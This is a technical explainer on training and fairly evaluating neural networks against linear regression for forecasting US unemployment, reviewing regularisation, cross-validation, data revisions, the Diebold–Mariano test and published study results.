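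The computer usually calculates each step from a small random batch of months, which is faster than using all of them. This method is called stochastic gradient descent, and one pass through the whole training set is called an epoch. Chi and colleagues ran 500 epochs for their first fit. Each time they added a month of data, they started from the previous weights and ran another 100 epochs.

OLS normally has a single best solution, so everyone who runs the same regression gets the same coefficients. Training a network can lead to many different sets of weights with similar errors on the training data. The result depends on the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the batches. The forecaster can't avoid this by giving every unit the same starting weights, because the units would then receive identical updates and stay identical.

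Training is slower when inputs have very different scales. In *Macroeconomic Indicator Forecasting with Deep Neural Networks*, Cook and Smalter Hall (2017) forecast US unemployment from its own history. They found networks easier to train on data scaled to between −1 and 1 or between 0 and 1. Buckmann and Joseph also limited each predictor, except the past change in unemployment, to the range between its 1st and 99th percentiles to keep a few extreme months from dominating. This slightly improved the network's accuracy and made no visible difference to ridge regression.

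The forecaster also has to choose the hyperparameters, which include the number of layers and units, the activation function and the strength of any penalty. Buckmann and Joseph tried 100 random combinations and repeated the search every three years of their test. Chi and colleagues ran about 11,500 training jobs on four graphics processors to cover every combination on their list.

### Limiting overfitting

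Forecasters have several ways to limit overfitting, and most networks use more than one. The closest to ridge regression is a penalty on the squared weights in every layer:

Σ(outcome − forecast)² + λ × (sum of all squared weights)

A network with no hidden layer and a penalty on its squared weights is the same as ridge regression. In gradient descent, the penalty shrinks every weight by a small percentage at each step, so it is also called weight decay. A network with small weights can't change its forecast sharply when a predictor changes slightly, so it is less likely to fit the noise in individual months.

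Chi and colleagues measured a model's complexity by how much its fitted values vary over the training data, on a scale from 0 for a constant forecast to 1 for a model with no penalty. Complexities of about 0.1 to 0.3 worked best. In their test period, which starts in 2000, a network with a complexity of 1 had an average absolute error 50% larger than that of a baseline that predicted the median past change every month. At a complexity of 0.2, the network's error was 6% smaller than the baseline's, but the difference was not statistically significant.

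Dropout leaves out a random selection of hidden units at each training step and updates only the weights of the others, as *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) explains. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) introduced the method and left out half the units each time. Without dropout, two units can have large, opposite effects that cancel out in every month except one, which lets the network fit that month perfectly. When dropout removes only one of them, the other's effect is no longer cancelled and the errors are large, so training reduces both effects. A layer of 8 units has 256 possible selections, and the finished network, which uses all its units, behaves roughly like an average of the networks that those selections define.

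Early stopping ends training before the network has fitted the noise. The forecaster holds back part of the training data, checks the error on it after each epoch and stops when that error no longer falls. Because the weights start small and grow during training, stopping early keeps them small. Goulet Coulombe notes that this has a similar effect to a ridge penalty.

The choice of which months to hold back matters for a series as persistent as unemployment. Cook and Smalter Hall held back every tenth month to monitor training. Their networks took the previous 36 months as inputs, so each held-back example was almost a copy of its neighbours in the training data. A network that has overfitted those neighbours can still do well on such an example, so the forecaster may stop training too late. Goulet Coulombe held back 15% of the data in blocks of six consecutive quarters, which leaves fewer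 near-copies, and repeated the split 50 times at random and averaged the resulting networks.

Averaging the forecasts of several networks is useful even when they all train on the same data. Each network's error has a part that comes from its random seed and a part that it shares with the others. If the seed parts are independent, averaging ten networks cuts the variance from the seeds to a tenth but leaves the shared part unchanged. For example, if ten forecasts are scattered around +0.5 points and the outcome is +1.5, the average still misses by about one point.

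Buckmann and Joseph made each forecast by averaging the predictions of 30 models, each trained on a different random resample of the data. This improved the accuracy of the neural network but not that of the linear models, which change much less from one resample to another.

A good network for a short economic series can be simple. Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models*, used one with a single hidden layer and the last 12 values of the series as inputs. They added a weight penalty, averaged networks with different starting weights and iterated the one-month forecast to reach longer horizons, as with an autoregression.

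### Networks that process the months in order

A network with 12 past values as inputs treats them as 12 separate predictors, without regard to their order. If a forecaster swapped the third and seventh lags throughout the data, the resulting network would be equivalent. Other network designs take the order into account.

A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights to each stretch of consecutive months. With weights of 1, −2 and 1, unemployment that goes from 5.0% to 4.8% and back to 5.0% gives a weighted sum of 5.0 − 9.6 + 5.0 = +0.4, while a steady rise from 4.8% to 4.9% to 5.0% gives zero. These weights therefore detect the bottom of a dip wherever it occurs in the series, and the network can learn weights like these during training.

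A recurrent network goes through the months one at a time and carries forward a summary of what came before, called the state:

state(t) = tanh(b + w × x(t) + v × state(t−1))

The weights are the same for every month. After the last month, an output layer turns the final state into a forecast. Old information fades quickly, which is the weakness of this design. If v is 0.8, any one month's influence on the state shrinks to 7% or less of its original size within a year.

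Long short-term memory (LSTM) networks reduce this problem by adding a second, longer-lasting memory. For each month, the network first computes four numbers from the new data and its own previous output. Three of them are gates between 0 and 1, here named keep, write and read. The fourth is a candidate value between −1 and 1. The network then updates its memory and produces an output:

new memory = keep × old memory + write × candidate

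output = read × tanh(new memory)

Suppose the old memory is 0.8, keep is 0.9, write is 0.5 and the candidate is −0.2. The new memory is 0.72 − 0.10 = 0.62. If read is 0.5, the output is 0.5 × tanh(0.62), or about 0.28. The new memory and the output both carry over to the next month, and the network uses the final month's output to make the forecast. If keep stays at 0.99, 89% of the original memory remains after a year. Because the gates depend on the data, a network could in principle keep its memory while unemployment is stable and overwrite it when unemployment jumps.

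The gates give an LSTM many weights, since every unit needs four weighted sums instead of one. Agyekum (2026), in *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve*, used an LSTM with 32 units to forecast Canadian inflation from the past 12 months of inflation and unemployment. It has about 4,500 weights and constants, compared with 25 for a linear regression on the same inputs, and the data covered only 172 months. Agyekum used dropout at a rate of 20% and decided when to stop training from the error on the training data. That error can keep falling while a network overfits, so this kind of early stopping gives little protection. The LSTM did well only at the shortest horizon, and Agyekum attributes its weaker results at longer horizons to likely overfitting.

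An LSTM that forecasts 12 months ahead has to go from the latest data to next year in one step. An encoder-decoder network splits this into smaller steps by joining two recurrent networks. The encoder compresses the history into a final state, and the decoder starts from that state and works forward through the forecast horizon. In the version that *Seasonal and Quantum-inspired Models for Neutron Monitor Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes, the decoder predicts the first month, uses that prediction as an input for the second month, and so on. During training, the forecaster can replace some of these predictions with the true values so that early mistakes don't distort later predictions.

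Cook and Smalter Hall expected an LSTM to predict the next month well but to do worse when it had to skip several months, so they added a decoder to fill in the months between. The LSTMs with and without a decoder differ much like iterated and direct regressions. However, Cook and Smalter Hall still trained a separate network for each horizon, so the 12-month network's weights were fitted to minimise errors at 12 months, as in a direct regression.

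Their encoder-decoder was the most accurate of their four designs at every horizon. But in later work, Carriero and colleagues also tried DeepAR, a complicated recurrent network that trains on all the series at once, and found it no more accurate overall than their network with a single hidden layer.

### How much the forecast depends on the seed

Buckmann and Joseph ran their whole experiment ten times with different seeds. For every month from 1990 to 2019, they recorded the gap between the highest and lowest of the ten forecasts of the 12-month change in unemployment. These are the gaps in percentage points:

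| | Average gap | Gap exceeded in one month out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Random forest | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Ridge regression | 0.05 | 0.08 |

A random forest averages many decision trees, each of which splits the data by yes-or-no questions about the predictors. The gap between the network's forecasts from different random seeds was almost half its average error of about 0.6 percentage points. In one month out of ten, the network could have forecast an unemployment rate of 4.5% with one seed and 5.0% or more with another, using the same data and method.

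Starting weights account for only part of these gaps, because each run also drew new resamples of the data and repeated the hyperparameter search. That is why even ridge regression has a gap. But each of the ten forecasts was already an average of 30 models, and single networks would probably have differed more.

Other studies report more stable results. Chi and colleagues found that their results were robust to the choice of seed, but their networks had at most eight units per layer and a penalty chosen to suit them, which leaves less room for variation. *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) tested a type of recurrent network whose internal weights stay at their random starting values. Average accuracy over many series hardly changed with the seed, but forecasts for single series could change, and an unlucky draw could produce a large error. A forecast of one country's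 unemployment rate carries this risk because it covers a single series.

The design of the network also affects how much its accuracy varies between training runs. Cook and Smalter Hall trained each of their networks 30 times. For forecasts 12 months ahead, the standard deviation of the mean absolute error across runs was 0.21 percentage points for the LSTM, 0.05 for a network of ordinary hidden layers and less than 0.01 for the encoder-decoder. A single run of the LSTM would therefore have been a poor guide to its typical accuracy.

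Buckmann and Joseph recommend training with several seeds and averaging the forecasts. If the ten forecasts for a month are normally distributed, an average gap of 0.27 points between the highest and lowest corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.09. Averaging all ten would reduce that to about 0.03. Buckmann and Joseph use this average in their main results, so each network forecast combines 300 trained networks.

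## Testing the two methods fairly

A network can appear to beat a regression purely because of the way someone ran the test. Most of the common mistakes favour the network, because a flexible model can exploit leaked information that a straight line cannot. A fair test of a 12-month forecast goes like this:

1. Choose the target, the error measure and the benchmarks before fitting anything. The benchmarks should include the no-change forecast, an autoregression and a penalised regression with the same predictors as the network.
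2. Divide the data by date and set the latest years aside as the test period.
3. At the first test month, fit every model on the data available at the time and make a forecast. Then move forward and refit.
4. Leave a gap of 12 months between the last predictors in the training data and the predictors used for the forecast.
5. Choose hyperparameters using only data from before the test period, or at least from before each forecast.
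6. Train the network with several random seeds and average the forecasts.
7. Score all the models once, on the same months.

Few studies do all of this. Buckmann and Joseph, for example, compared their models with two autoregressions but not with a no-change forecast.

### Moving through the test period

The gap in step 4 is easy to forget. For a forecast made in December 2005, the last usable training example starts from December 2004, because the next one, starting from January 2005, has an outcome that wasn't known until January 2006. In a spreadsheet with one row per month, each row holds the predictors and the outcome from a year later, so a forecaster who keeps every row up to December 2005 trains the model on 12 outcomes that were not yet known.

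As the test moves forward, the training data can either grow (an expanding window) or cover a fixed number of recent years (a rolling window). An expanding window gives the model more examples, while a rolling window drops old data that may no longer be relevant. Either allows a fair comparison if every model uses the same one.

Refitting a network every month takes a lot of computation. Buckmann and Joseph made 359 monthly forecasts with an expanding window, but retrained the network and the other models with many predictors only once a year. They report that yearly retraining reduced accuracy only slightly in normal times and did not affect the comparison. They refitted the benchmark autoregressions every month, which if anything gave the benchmarks an advantage.

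Chi and colleagues used a stricter design with three periods. They chose the hyperparameters by forecasting the months from 1980 to 1999, froze them, and then scored the model on the months from 2000 to 2024. Only the scores for 2000 to 2024 fairly measure accuracy, because they used the earlier months to choose the hyperparameters.

### Choosing hyperparameters by cross-validation

Cross-validation scores each candidate setting on data that the model did not see in training, without using the test period. In ordinary five-fold cross-validation, the computer assigns every month at random to one of five groups, or folds. It trains the model on four folds, measures the error on the fifth, and repeats this until it has measured the error on every fold. The forecaster keeps the setting with the lowest average error.

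Random folds have the same weakness as Cook and Smalter Hall's method of holding back every tenth month. For each held-back month, there is a 96% chance that at least one of its two neighbours is in the training data. Neighbouring months are nearly identical, so the search may result in too weak a penalty.

Blocked cross-validation instead divides the history into five consecutive blocks and holds back each in turn. A variant called hv-block also drops some months on either side of the held-back block from the training data. Buckmann and Joseph dropped 12 on each side. With 360 months of data, each block has 72 months, and the model trains on 264 of the other 288, or 276 if the held-back block is the first or last. Some training months come after the held-back ones, but this is harmless as long as they all come before the forecast date.

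The third option holds back only the end of the training data, so the observations stay in chronological order. Petropoulos and colleagues point out that this uses the data inefficiently, which matters most when there is little of it.

Researchers disagree about whether to choose validation data at random or in time order. *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?* (Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues, 2019) recommends ordinary five-fold cross-validation, which uses random folds. The paper compares it with time-ordered validation on the last 25% of the training data, using forecasts of five US series, including unemployment. Ordinary cross-validation was at least as good for almost every series and horizon. Time-ordered validation did badly mainly in recessions, probably because the last 25% of the data often covers an expansion, and settings that suit an expansion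 can fail when a recession starts, whereas random folds nearly always include some recession months.

The choice of validation method had a small effect. In linear models, time-ordered validation lowered R-squared by 1.3 to 1.4 percentage points compared with choosing the model by BIC, while ordinary cross-validation made no significant difference. In quarterly data on output, spending, income and prices, however, ordinary cross-validation did slightly worse than time-ordered validation.

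Buckmann and Joseph preferred hv-block cross-validation. The choice between hv-block and ordinary folds made little difference for the neural network, the random forest and the linear models. But hv-block was clearly better for gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, and for support vector regression, another nonlinear method.

These findings don't contradict each other, because Goulet Coulombe and colleagues did not try blocked cross-validation and Buckmann and Joseph did not try time-ordered validation. The wider literature is also mixed. *Evaluating time series forecasting models* (2019) describes a simulation study in which random folds were significantly worse than blocked ones, but warns that such simulations use artificial series without the shifts found in real data. *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting* (2021) notes that ordinary cross-validation has beaten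 time-ordered validation in some experiments, even though it wrongly assumes independent observations.

For a 12-month unemployment forecast, hv-block cross-validation is a sensible default. It removes near-copies of the test data and still uses every recession in the training data. If the more accurate model changes with the type of cross-validation, the two models are probably too close in accuracy to rank.

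### Faults that flatter a model

Random folds may be acceptable for choosing a penalty, but not for the final test. US unemployment was 4.7% in September, October and November 2007, and 6.1%, 6.5% and 6.8% in the same months of 2008. The 12-month changes were therefore +1.4, +1.8 and +2.1 points. If a random split puts the September and November changes in the training data and the October change in the test data, a flexible model can interpolate and forecast about +1.75. Its error would be only 0.05 points at the start of the worst recession in decades, but we couldn't tell from this what the model would have forecast in October 2007. A regression with ten coefficients can't fit individual months so closely, so it gains much less from having the neighboring months in its training data.

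Using predictors before they are published is a subtler fault. A forecast dated 31 October can't use October's industrial production, because the Federal Reserve doesn't publish it until mid-November. A forecaster also uses information too early by calculating factors, or the averages used to rescale the predictors, from the whole history including the test period. Buckmann and Joseph calculated their factors from the training data alone and updated them every year.

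Tuning on the test period can exaggerate a method's accuracy, as the results of Chi and colleagues show. They tried ten levels of complexity above zero for their network. In the validation period, the best level for the median forecast was 0.1, which cut the average absolute error by 5.6% compared with a constant forecast. The same level cut the error by 4.7% in the test period. If they had chosen the level on the test period, they would have picked 0.2 and reported a cut of 5.8%. The exaggeration is small here because there were few levels to choose from and they gave similar forecasts. A search over thousands of settings can produce a much larger one.

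Picking the best of many training runs has the same effect. The standard deviation across Cook and Smalter Hall's 30 LSTM runs was 0.21 points. If the errors were normally distributed, the best run would look about 0.43 points better than a typical one, and nobody could have known in advance which run it would be. The same problem arises when researchers try twenty network designs and report only the best one in the abstract.

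The last fault is to handicap the regression. Some comparisons give the network the past year of unemployment rates and the regression only a few other series, such as production and interest rates. When both forecast next month's level, the network can start from last month's rate, say 4.7%, while the regression has to start near the long-run average, which is about 5.7% in the United States. The network then wins easily, but an AR(1) model, which uses only last month's rate, would also have beaten the regression. *Forecasting in the Fog* (Agyekum and Obese, 2026), a study of US inflation forecasts, avoided this problem by including an OLS regression with the same nine predictors as its machine-learning models. Comparing a carefully penalised network with an OLS regression on a hundred series is also unfair, because a ridge penalty would fix most of the regression's problems.

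### Publication delays and revisions

Even a test that uses only data from periods before each forecast can include figures that did not exist at the time. The first estimate of US output growth for the first quarter of 2022 was −1.4%. It was revised to −1.5% a month later and to −1.6% a month after that. A test that uses today's database gives the model the latest revision, even for forecasts dated before that revision was published.

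The Bureau of Labor Statistics revises the unemployment rate for a different reason. Each new year of data alters the estimated seasonal pattern, so the bureau recalculates the pattern at the end of each year and revises the previous five years of rates in January, according to *Revisions to seasonally adjusted national household survey labor force series* (2025). The rate for October 2008 therefore became final only in January 2013, and it reflects seasonal patterns up to the end of 2012. Agyekum and Obese found that 58% of monthly US unemployment rates since 2000 had been revised at least once, compared with nearly all the payroll figures. These revisions to the unemployment rate are usually no more than 0.1 percentage points, which hardly matters for a forecast a year ahead but can matter for one a month ahead.

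Forecasters can get real-time data on individual series from ALFRED, the St. Louis Fed's archive of past versions of economic data. Agyekum and Obese used it to run every model on both real-time and revised data. For inflation 12 months ahead, the OLS regression with nine predictors had a root mean squared error of 2.17 points on real-time data and 1.78 on revised data. An AR1 model had an error of 2.01 points on both.

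That gap probably overstates the harm from ordinary revisions. Agyekum and Obese's data include a revision of 15 percentage points to annual output growth, which they attribute to a benchmark update in 2023. Genuine revisions to annual growth are rarely more than a point or two, so it is more likely that some of their growth rates were calculated from figures before and after a change of base year. A forecaster can prevent this by calculating each growth rate from a single edition of the data.

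Buckmann and Joseph checked whether real-time data changed their results for unemployment. They used the monthly editions of FRED-MD, which begin in August 1999, to make forecasts for August 2000 to November 2019. Each edition ends with the previous month's figures, so a forecast for a year from today has to look 13 months past the latest data. These are the mean absolute errors in percentage points:

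| | Real-time data, 13 months | Real-time data, 12 months | Revised data, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Neural network | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| AR1 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Ridge regression | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The ranking is the same in every column. The second and third columns show that revisions made almost no difference, while the extra month in the first column added 0.01 to 0.03 points. The check is imperfect because some early editions lack consumption, business loans or personal income, and Buckmann and Joseph filled those gaps with revised figures. But it is good evidence that the network's lead over ridge regression did not come from revised data.

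Researchers use the term "real-time" loosely. Chi and colleagues call their test forecasts "fully real-time", meaning that the model never trains on later months, but they acknowledge that they did not account for data revisions or release dates.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

Suppose the network's average error is 0.05 points lower than the regression's. This could be luck. Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed the standard test for such differences in 1995. For each month, take the difference between the two models' losses, here their absolute errors:

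d(t) = |regression error| − |network error|

The test statistic is the average difference divided by its standard error:

DM = average of d / √(V/n)

V = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γₕ₋₁)

Here n is the number of forecasts and h is the horizon in months. γ₀ is the variance of d, and γₖ is the covariance between d in one month and its value k months earlier. If the two models are equally accurate on average, the statistic should fall between about −2 and 2 in 95% of tests.

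The covariances matter because 12-month forecasts overlap. A surprise jump in unemployment in March affects the errors of all twelve forecasts whose year includes March. The sum stops at h − 1 because, as *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains, the errors of ideal forecasts are correlated over at most that many months, although real forecasts can stay wrong in the same direction for longer.

If the mean difference over 359 months is 0.05 points with a standard deviation of 0.4, and the months are independent, V is 0.4², or 0.16. The standard error is then 0.4/√359 = 0.021, and the statistic is about 2.4, which looks like clear evidence for the network.

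Suppose the correlation between the differences falls linearly from 1 for the same month to 0 for months a year apart, in proportion to how much the forecasts overlap. V is then twelve times as large, as if there were only about 30 independent observations (359/12). The standard error rises to 0.073 and the statistic drops to about 0.7. Two equally accurate models would produce a difference at least this large about half the time.

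With this much overlap, the network's lead would have to be about 0.15 points to reach a statistic of 2. The test would have to cover about 256 years to confirm a lead of 0.05 points.

The choice of h can change the test's result. Buckmann and Joseph set it to 1 in their main tests, which treats the months as independent. They acknowledge that this biases the comparison with the autoregressions. When they set h to 12, the random forest was no longer significantly better than the autoregression in root mean squared error. Their network and ridge forecasts are also for overlapping 12-month changes, so the p-values for those models are probably too low as well.

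The test has other weaknesses in small samples. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) notes that it assumes the differences have a stable average and that their correlation dies out reasonably fast, and that the usual normal approximation can be poor when there are few forecasts. Agyekum, like Agyekum and Obese, used a common correction that multiplies the statistic by

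√[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n) / n]

For 359 forecasts at 12 months this is 0.97, so it changes little. For 60 forecasts it is 0.81.

A large improvement in accuracy can still fail the test. At six months, Agyekum and Obese's gradient boosting model had a root mean squared error 35% lower than that of a Phillips curve regression, but the test statistic was 1.67 in its favour, with a p-value of 0.097. Of their twelve comparisons between machine-learning models and the Phillips curve, this was the only one with a p-value below 0.1, and chance alone would produce about one. The inflation surge that began in 2021 dominated the errors, and even a large episode is limited evidence on its own.

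One model may forecast unemployment better in recessions and the other in calm years. *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time* (2024) points out that the Diebold–Mariano test loses power when the models differ in accuracy in only part of the test period, and may have none if their advantages at different times cancel out. Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi proposed a fluctuation test in 2010 that calculates the statistic over a moving window instead. The window has to be short to isolate a recession, but the fluctuation test becomes unreliable in small samples when the window is as short as a tenth of the test period.

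## Accuracy in tests on US unemployment

Published tests give conflicting results on whether neural networks forecast US unemployment more accurately than linear regression. In one, a network's average error a year ahead was a third smaller than an autoregression's. In another, replacing the network's nonlinear functions with linear ones barely changed its accuracy. Much of the conflict comes from differences in the forecast horizon, the benchmark regression and the data given to each model.

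### Early tests, 1996 to 2005

Milam Aiken published one of the first neural network forecasts of US unemployment in 1996. A year later, Norman Swanson and Halbert White ran a more demanding test on nine US economic series, including unemployment. They refitted every model as the test moved forward in time and compared the models with survey forecasts. Linear vector autoregressions were often the most accurate, ahead of both the networks and the surveys.

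In 1998, James Stock and Mark Watson widened the comparison to 49 methods and 215 monthly US series, forecasting each series only from its own past values. The best single method was an autoregression fitted to either the level of the series or its change, depending on the result of a statistical test. Averaging the forecasts of several methods gave more accurate results.

Networks could still suit unemployment in particular despite these two results, because unemployment rises faster than it falls, unlike many other series. Saeed Moshiri and Laura Brown tested this in 2004 on the United States and four other countries. Their networks forecast unemployment about as well as other models that used only its past values, and in some cases better. In 2005 Timo Teräsvirta, Dick van Dijk and Marcelo Medeiros compared methods on 47 monthly series from the G7 countries. A smooth transition autoregression,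 which shifts gradually between two sets of linear weights, was generally more accurate than a linear autoregression. The results for networks were mixed. At long horizons, a regularised network was more accurate than one built up unit by unit.

Chi and colleagues conclude from the tests of this period that nonlinear models were little more accurate than linear benchmarks. Nonlinear models with many predictors were also slow to fit, so most forecasters kept using linear ones. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues attribute the poor record of the older nonlinear models to overfitting and argue that newer methods can avoid it with careful regularisation.

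### Forecasts from past unemployment alone

The most favourable result for networks comes from Cook and Smalter Hall, who worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City. Their networks used only the unemployment rate of the previous 36 months and its first and second differences. They trained the networks on data from 1963 to 1996 and tested them on the quarters from 1997 to 2015. For comparison, they took the errors of an autoregression that the Philadelphia Fed publishes alongside the SPF, and the errors of the SPF's median forecast. These are the mean absolute errors in percentage points, with each network's figure averaged over 30 training runs:

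| | Current quarter | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Ordinary hidden layers | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| LSTM | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| Convolutional | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 1.12 |
| Autoregression | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| SPF median | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

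In forecasts 12 months ahead, the encoder-decoder's error was 32% smaller than the autoregression's and about the same as the SPF's. The other three networks had the same inputs but much larger errors, and two of them were less accurate than the autoregression. The four networks' average error was 0.91 points, the same as the autoregression's, so a forecaster who had picked one of them at random in 1997 could have expected no gain over the autoregression.

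Combining training runs helped the weaker designs. Cook and Smalter Hall used a simple linear model to combine the forecasts of all 30 runs, which lowered the 12-month error of the network with ordinary hidden layers from 0.87 to 0.78 and that of the LSTM from 1.02 to 0.90, but made no difference to the encoder-decoder's. A combination of all four designs had an error of 0.83, well above the encoder-decoder's. For the current quarter, this combination was less accurate than the combined forecast of any single design, which suggests that the combining weights overfitted.

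They used every tenth month for validation, which left near-copies of those months in the training data. This is more likely to have hurt the networks than helped them, by letting them train for too long. It can't explain the encoder-decoder's success, because all the test months came after 1996 and the split could not leak information about them.

Another reason for doubt is that the networks used the latest version of the unemployment rate, while SPF panellists had only the figures published at the time. Cook and Smalter Hall put the average revision from first to final figure at 0.09 points and the largest at 0.23, and assumed that the effect on accuracy was negligible. That assumption is reasonable for forecasts a year ahead, where the error was 0.62 points, but not for the current quarter, where the average revision was twice the size of the encoder-decoder's error.

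The networks may also have had newer data than the panel. SPF panellists normally reply when they know the unemployment rate for the first month of the quarter. Cook and Smalter Hall don't explain which months of data the networks had at that point, or how they matched monthly forecasts to the panel's quarterly averages. The errors for the current quarter are consistent with the encoder-decoder having had a second month of data. US unemployment moved by just over 0.1 points in an average month during the test. A forecaster who knew only the first month of a quarter and predicted no further change would have missed the quarterly average by roughly 0.08 points, which is close to the SPF's error of 0.10. One who also knew the second month would have missed by a third of the last month's change, or about 0.04 points, which matches the encoder-decoder's error.

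The results at other horizons also fit the explanation that the network had an extra month of data, though this doesn't prove it. The encoder-decoder's lead over the SPF shrank from 56% for the current quarter to 20% at three months and 2%, or 0.01 points, at 12 months, as one would expect if the lead came from newer data. In the real-time test by Buckmann and Joseph, forecasting 13 months ahead instead of 12 added 0.01 to 0.03 points to the error, so one extra month of data could account for the entire 12-month lead.

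The lead of 0.29 points over the autoregression is too large for an extra month to explain, but a weak benchmark might account for part of it. In the same real-time test, an AR1 had an error of 0.72 points at 13 months between 2000 and 2019, well below the 0.91 of the Philadelphia Fed's autoregression. The periods differ, but both include the 2008–09 recession. The Philadelphia Fed's model predicts the level of unemployment directly from past levels, so it can do badly when unemployment stays far from its long-run average for years.

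A network that matched professional forecasters a year ahead using only past unemployment data would still be impressive, but this result comes from one of four designs, in a test period with two recessions.

Aaron Kreiner and John Duca similarly reported in 2020 that their machine-learning model, trained on data from FRED, the St. Louis Fed's public database, had outperformed the SPF since 2001. This evidence is also weaker if the model used figures that the panellists could not have seen when they replied.

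### One year ahead with other predictors

A network has more scope to find nonlinear effects when it can also use series such as industrial production and share prices. Buckmann and Joseph tested this in their Bank of England paper, which forecasts the 12-month change in unemployment. Their models used the latest 12-month change in unemployment and the recent movements of nine other series:

- industrial production, consumption and real personal income
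- share prices and the three-month Treasury bill rate
- business loans and the money supply
- consumer prices and the oil price

They measured most of these movements over three months and gave each model one value per series. The test covers 359 monthly forecasts from January 1990 to November 2019. These are the mean absolute errors in percentage points:

| | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 0.559 |
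| Support vector regression | 0.565 |
| Random forest | 0.581 |
| Neural network | 0.589 |
| AR1 | 0.608 |
| Autoregression with up to 12 lags | 0.626 |
| Lasso | 0.637 |
| Ridge regression | 0.639 |
| OLS regression | 0.648 |

All four nonlinear methods beat all five linear ones, but the neural network was the least accurate of the four. Its error was 8% smaller than that of ridge regression, which had the same inputs, and only 3% smaller than that of the AR1. Most of its lead came after September 2008.

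Ridge regression, lasso and OLS were all less accurate than the AR1, so adding nine series to a linear model made its forecasts worse than using past unemployment alone. The AR1 also iterated a one-month equation while the other models forecast 12 months ahead directly, but this difference is too small to explain the gap. In the earlier tests on 170 series, iterating lowered the mean squared error at 12 months by only about 3%. A more likely explanation is that the effects of the nine series were nonlinear or changed over time.

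Buckmann and Joseph's significance tests do not settle whether the network was better than ridge regression, because they only compare the best model, gradient boosting, with each of the others. The p-value was 0.009 for the comparison with the network and 0.063 for the comparison with the AR1, even though the AR1 had the larger error. This can happen because gradient boosting and the network make similar mistakes in the same months, so the difference between their errors varies little and even a small average difference can be significant. The AR1 makes different mistakes, so the difference varies more and a larger average could still be due to chance.

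These p-values also don't account for the overlap between the 12-month forecasts. When Buckmann and Joseph allowed for that overlap, the random forest's lead over the AR1 was no longer significant. The network's lead is at least as doubtful, because its average absolute error was closer to the AR1's than the random forest's was.

Another set of their results shows how much a looser test could have flattered the network. To study what the models had learned, Buckmann and Joseph also trained them on random resamples of the whole history, and had each model predict the months missing from its own resample. They point out that these predictions use future data. The comparison with the proper test is striking:

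| | Proper test | Random resamples |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.589 | 0.452 |
| Ridge regression | 0.639 | 0.584 |
| Network's lead | 0.050 | 0.132 |

The network's error fell by 23% and ridge regression's by 9%, so the network's lead more than doubled. Part of the fall is a genuine benefit of having more recessions to learn from. But, as with any random split, the training data also contained months nearly identical to those left out.

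The inputs mattered more than the choice between a network and a regression. When Buckmann and Joseph replaced the hand-picked series with three factors, the network's error was 0.53 points and that of OLS was 0.54, both lower than that of the best model with hand-picked series. This change of inputs lowered the error of OLS by 0.11 points, whereas replacing OLS with a network while keeping the hand-picked series lowered the error by only 0.06.

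The abstract of the journal version, *An Interpretable Machine Learning Workflow with an Application to Economic Forecasting* (Buckmann and Joseph, 2023), states that machine-learning models outperform conventional linear ones. For networks, this fairly describes the results with hand-picked series, but with factors the difference is 0.01 points, which is too small to matter to anyone using the forecast. Buckmann and Joseph still prefer hand-picked series because factors often have no clear economic meaning.

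### Results by horizon

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues offer the best evidence on how the value of nonlinearity changes with the forecast horizon. They forecast the average change in unemployment over the next 1, 3, 9, 12 and 24 months, testing each horizon on 456 months between 1980 and 2017. Some models used only past unemployment, while others also used factors from the 134 series then in FRED-MD. Each linear model had a nonlinear counterpart with the same inputs, so the comparison isolates the effect of nonlinearity better than most.

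Their main nonlinear models were random forests and kernel ridge regression, not neural networks. They refitted the models throughout the test and considered it impractical to choose a network's design by cross-validation each time. They ran neural networks and boosted trees only as a check, over all five target series together, and reached similar conclusions about long horizons.

Kernel ridge regression compares the present with every past month in the training data:

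forecast = α₁k₁ + α₂k₂ + … + αₜkₜ

kᵢ = exp(−dᵢ² / 2σ²)

Here dᵢ is the distance between today's predictors and those of month i, and the α's are fitted with a ridge penalty. The value of k is 1 for a past month whose predictors exactly match today's, 0.14 at a distance of 2σ, and almost zero at 4σ. The forecast therefore depends mostly on months that resembled the present one, so at the start of a downturn it relies on earlier downturns. Like OLS, the model has a closed-form solution and needs no random seed.

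The next table shows root mean squared errors for unemployment, divided by those of an autoregression that uses BIC to choose its lags. The autoregression's error was about one percentage point for forecasts 12 months ahead. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues used ordinary five-fold cross-validation to choose the settings for all the models shown.

| | 1 month | 3 months | 9 months | 12 months | 24 months |
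|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge, past unemployment only | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Linear regression on factors | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Random forest on factors | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Kernel ridge on factors | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Ridge regression on all series | 1.25 | 0.99 | 1.06 | 1.08 | 1.02 |

The linear regression on factors was as accurate as its nonlinear counterparts when forecasting one and three months ahead. Kernel ridge regression on the same factors had a 12% smaller error than the linear regression at 12 months and a 13% smaller error at 24 months.

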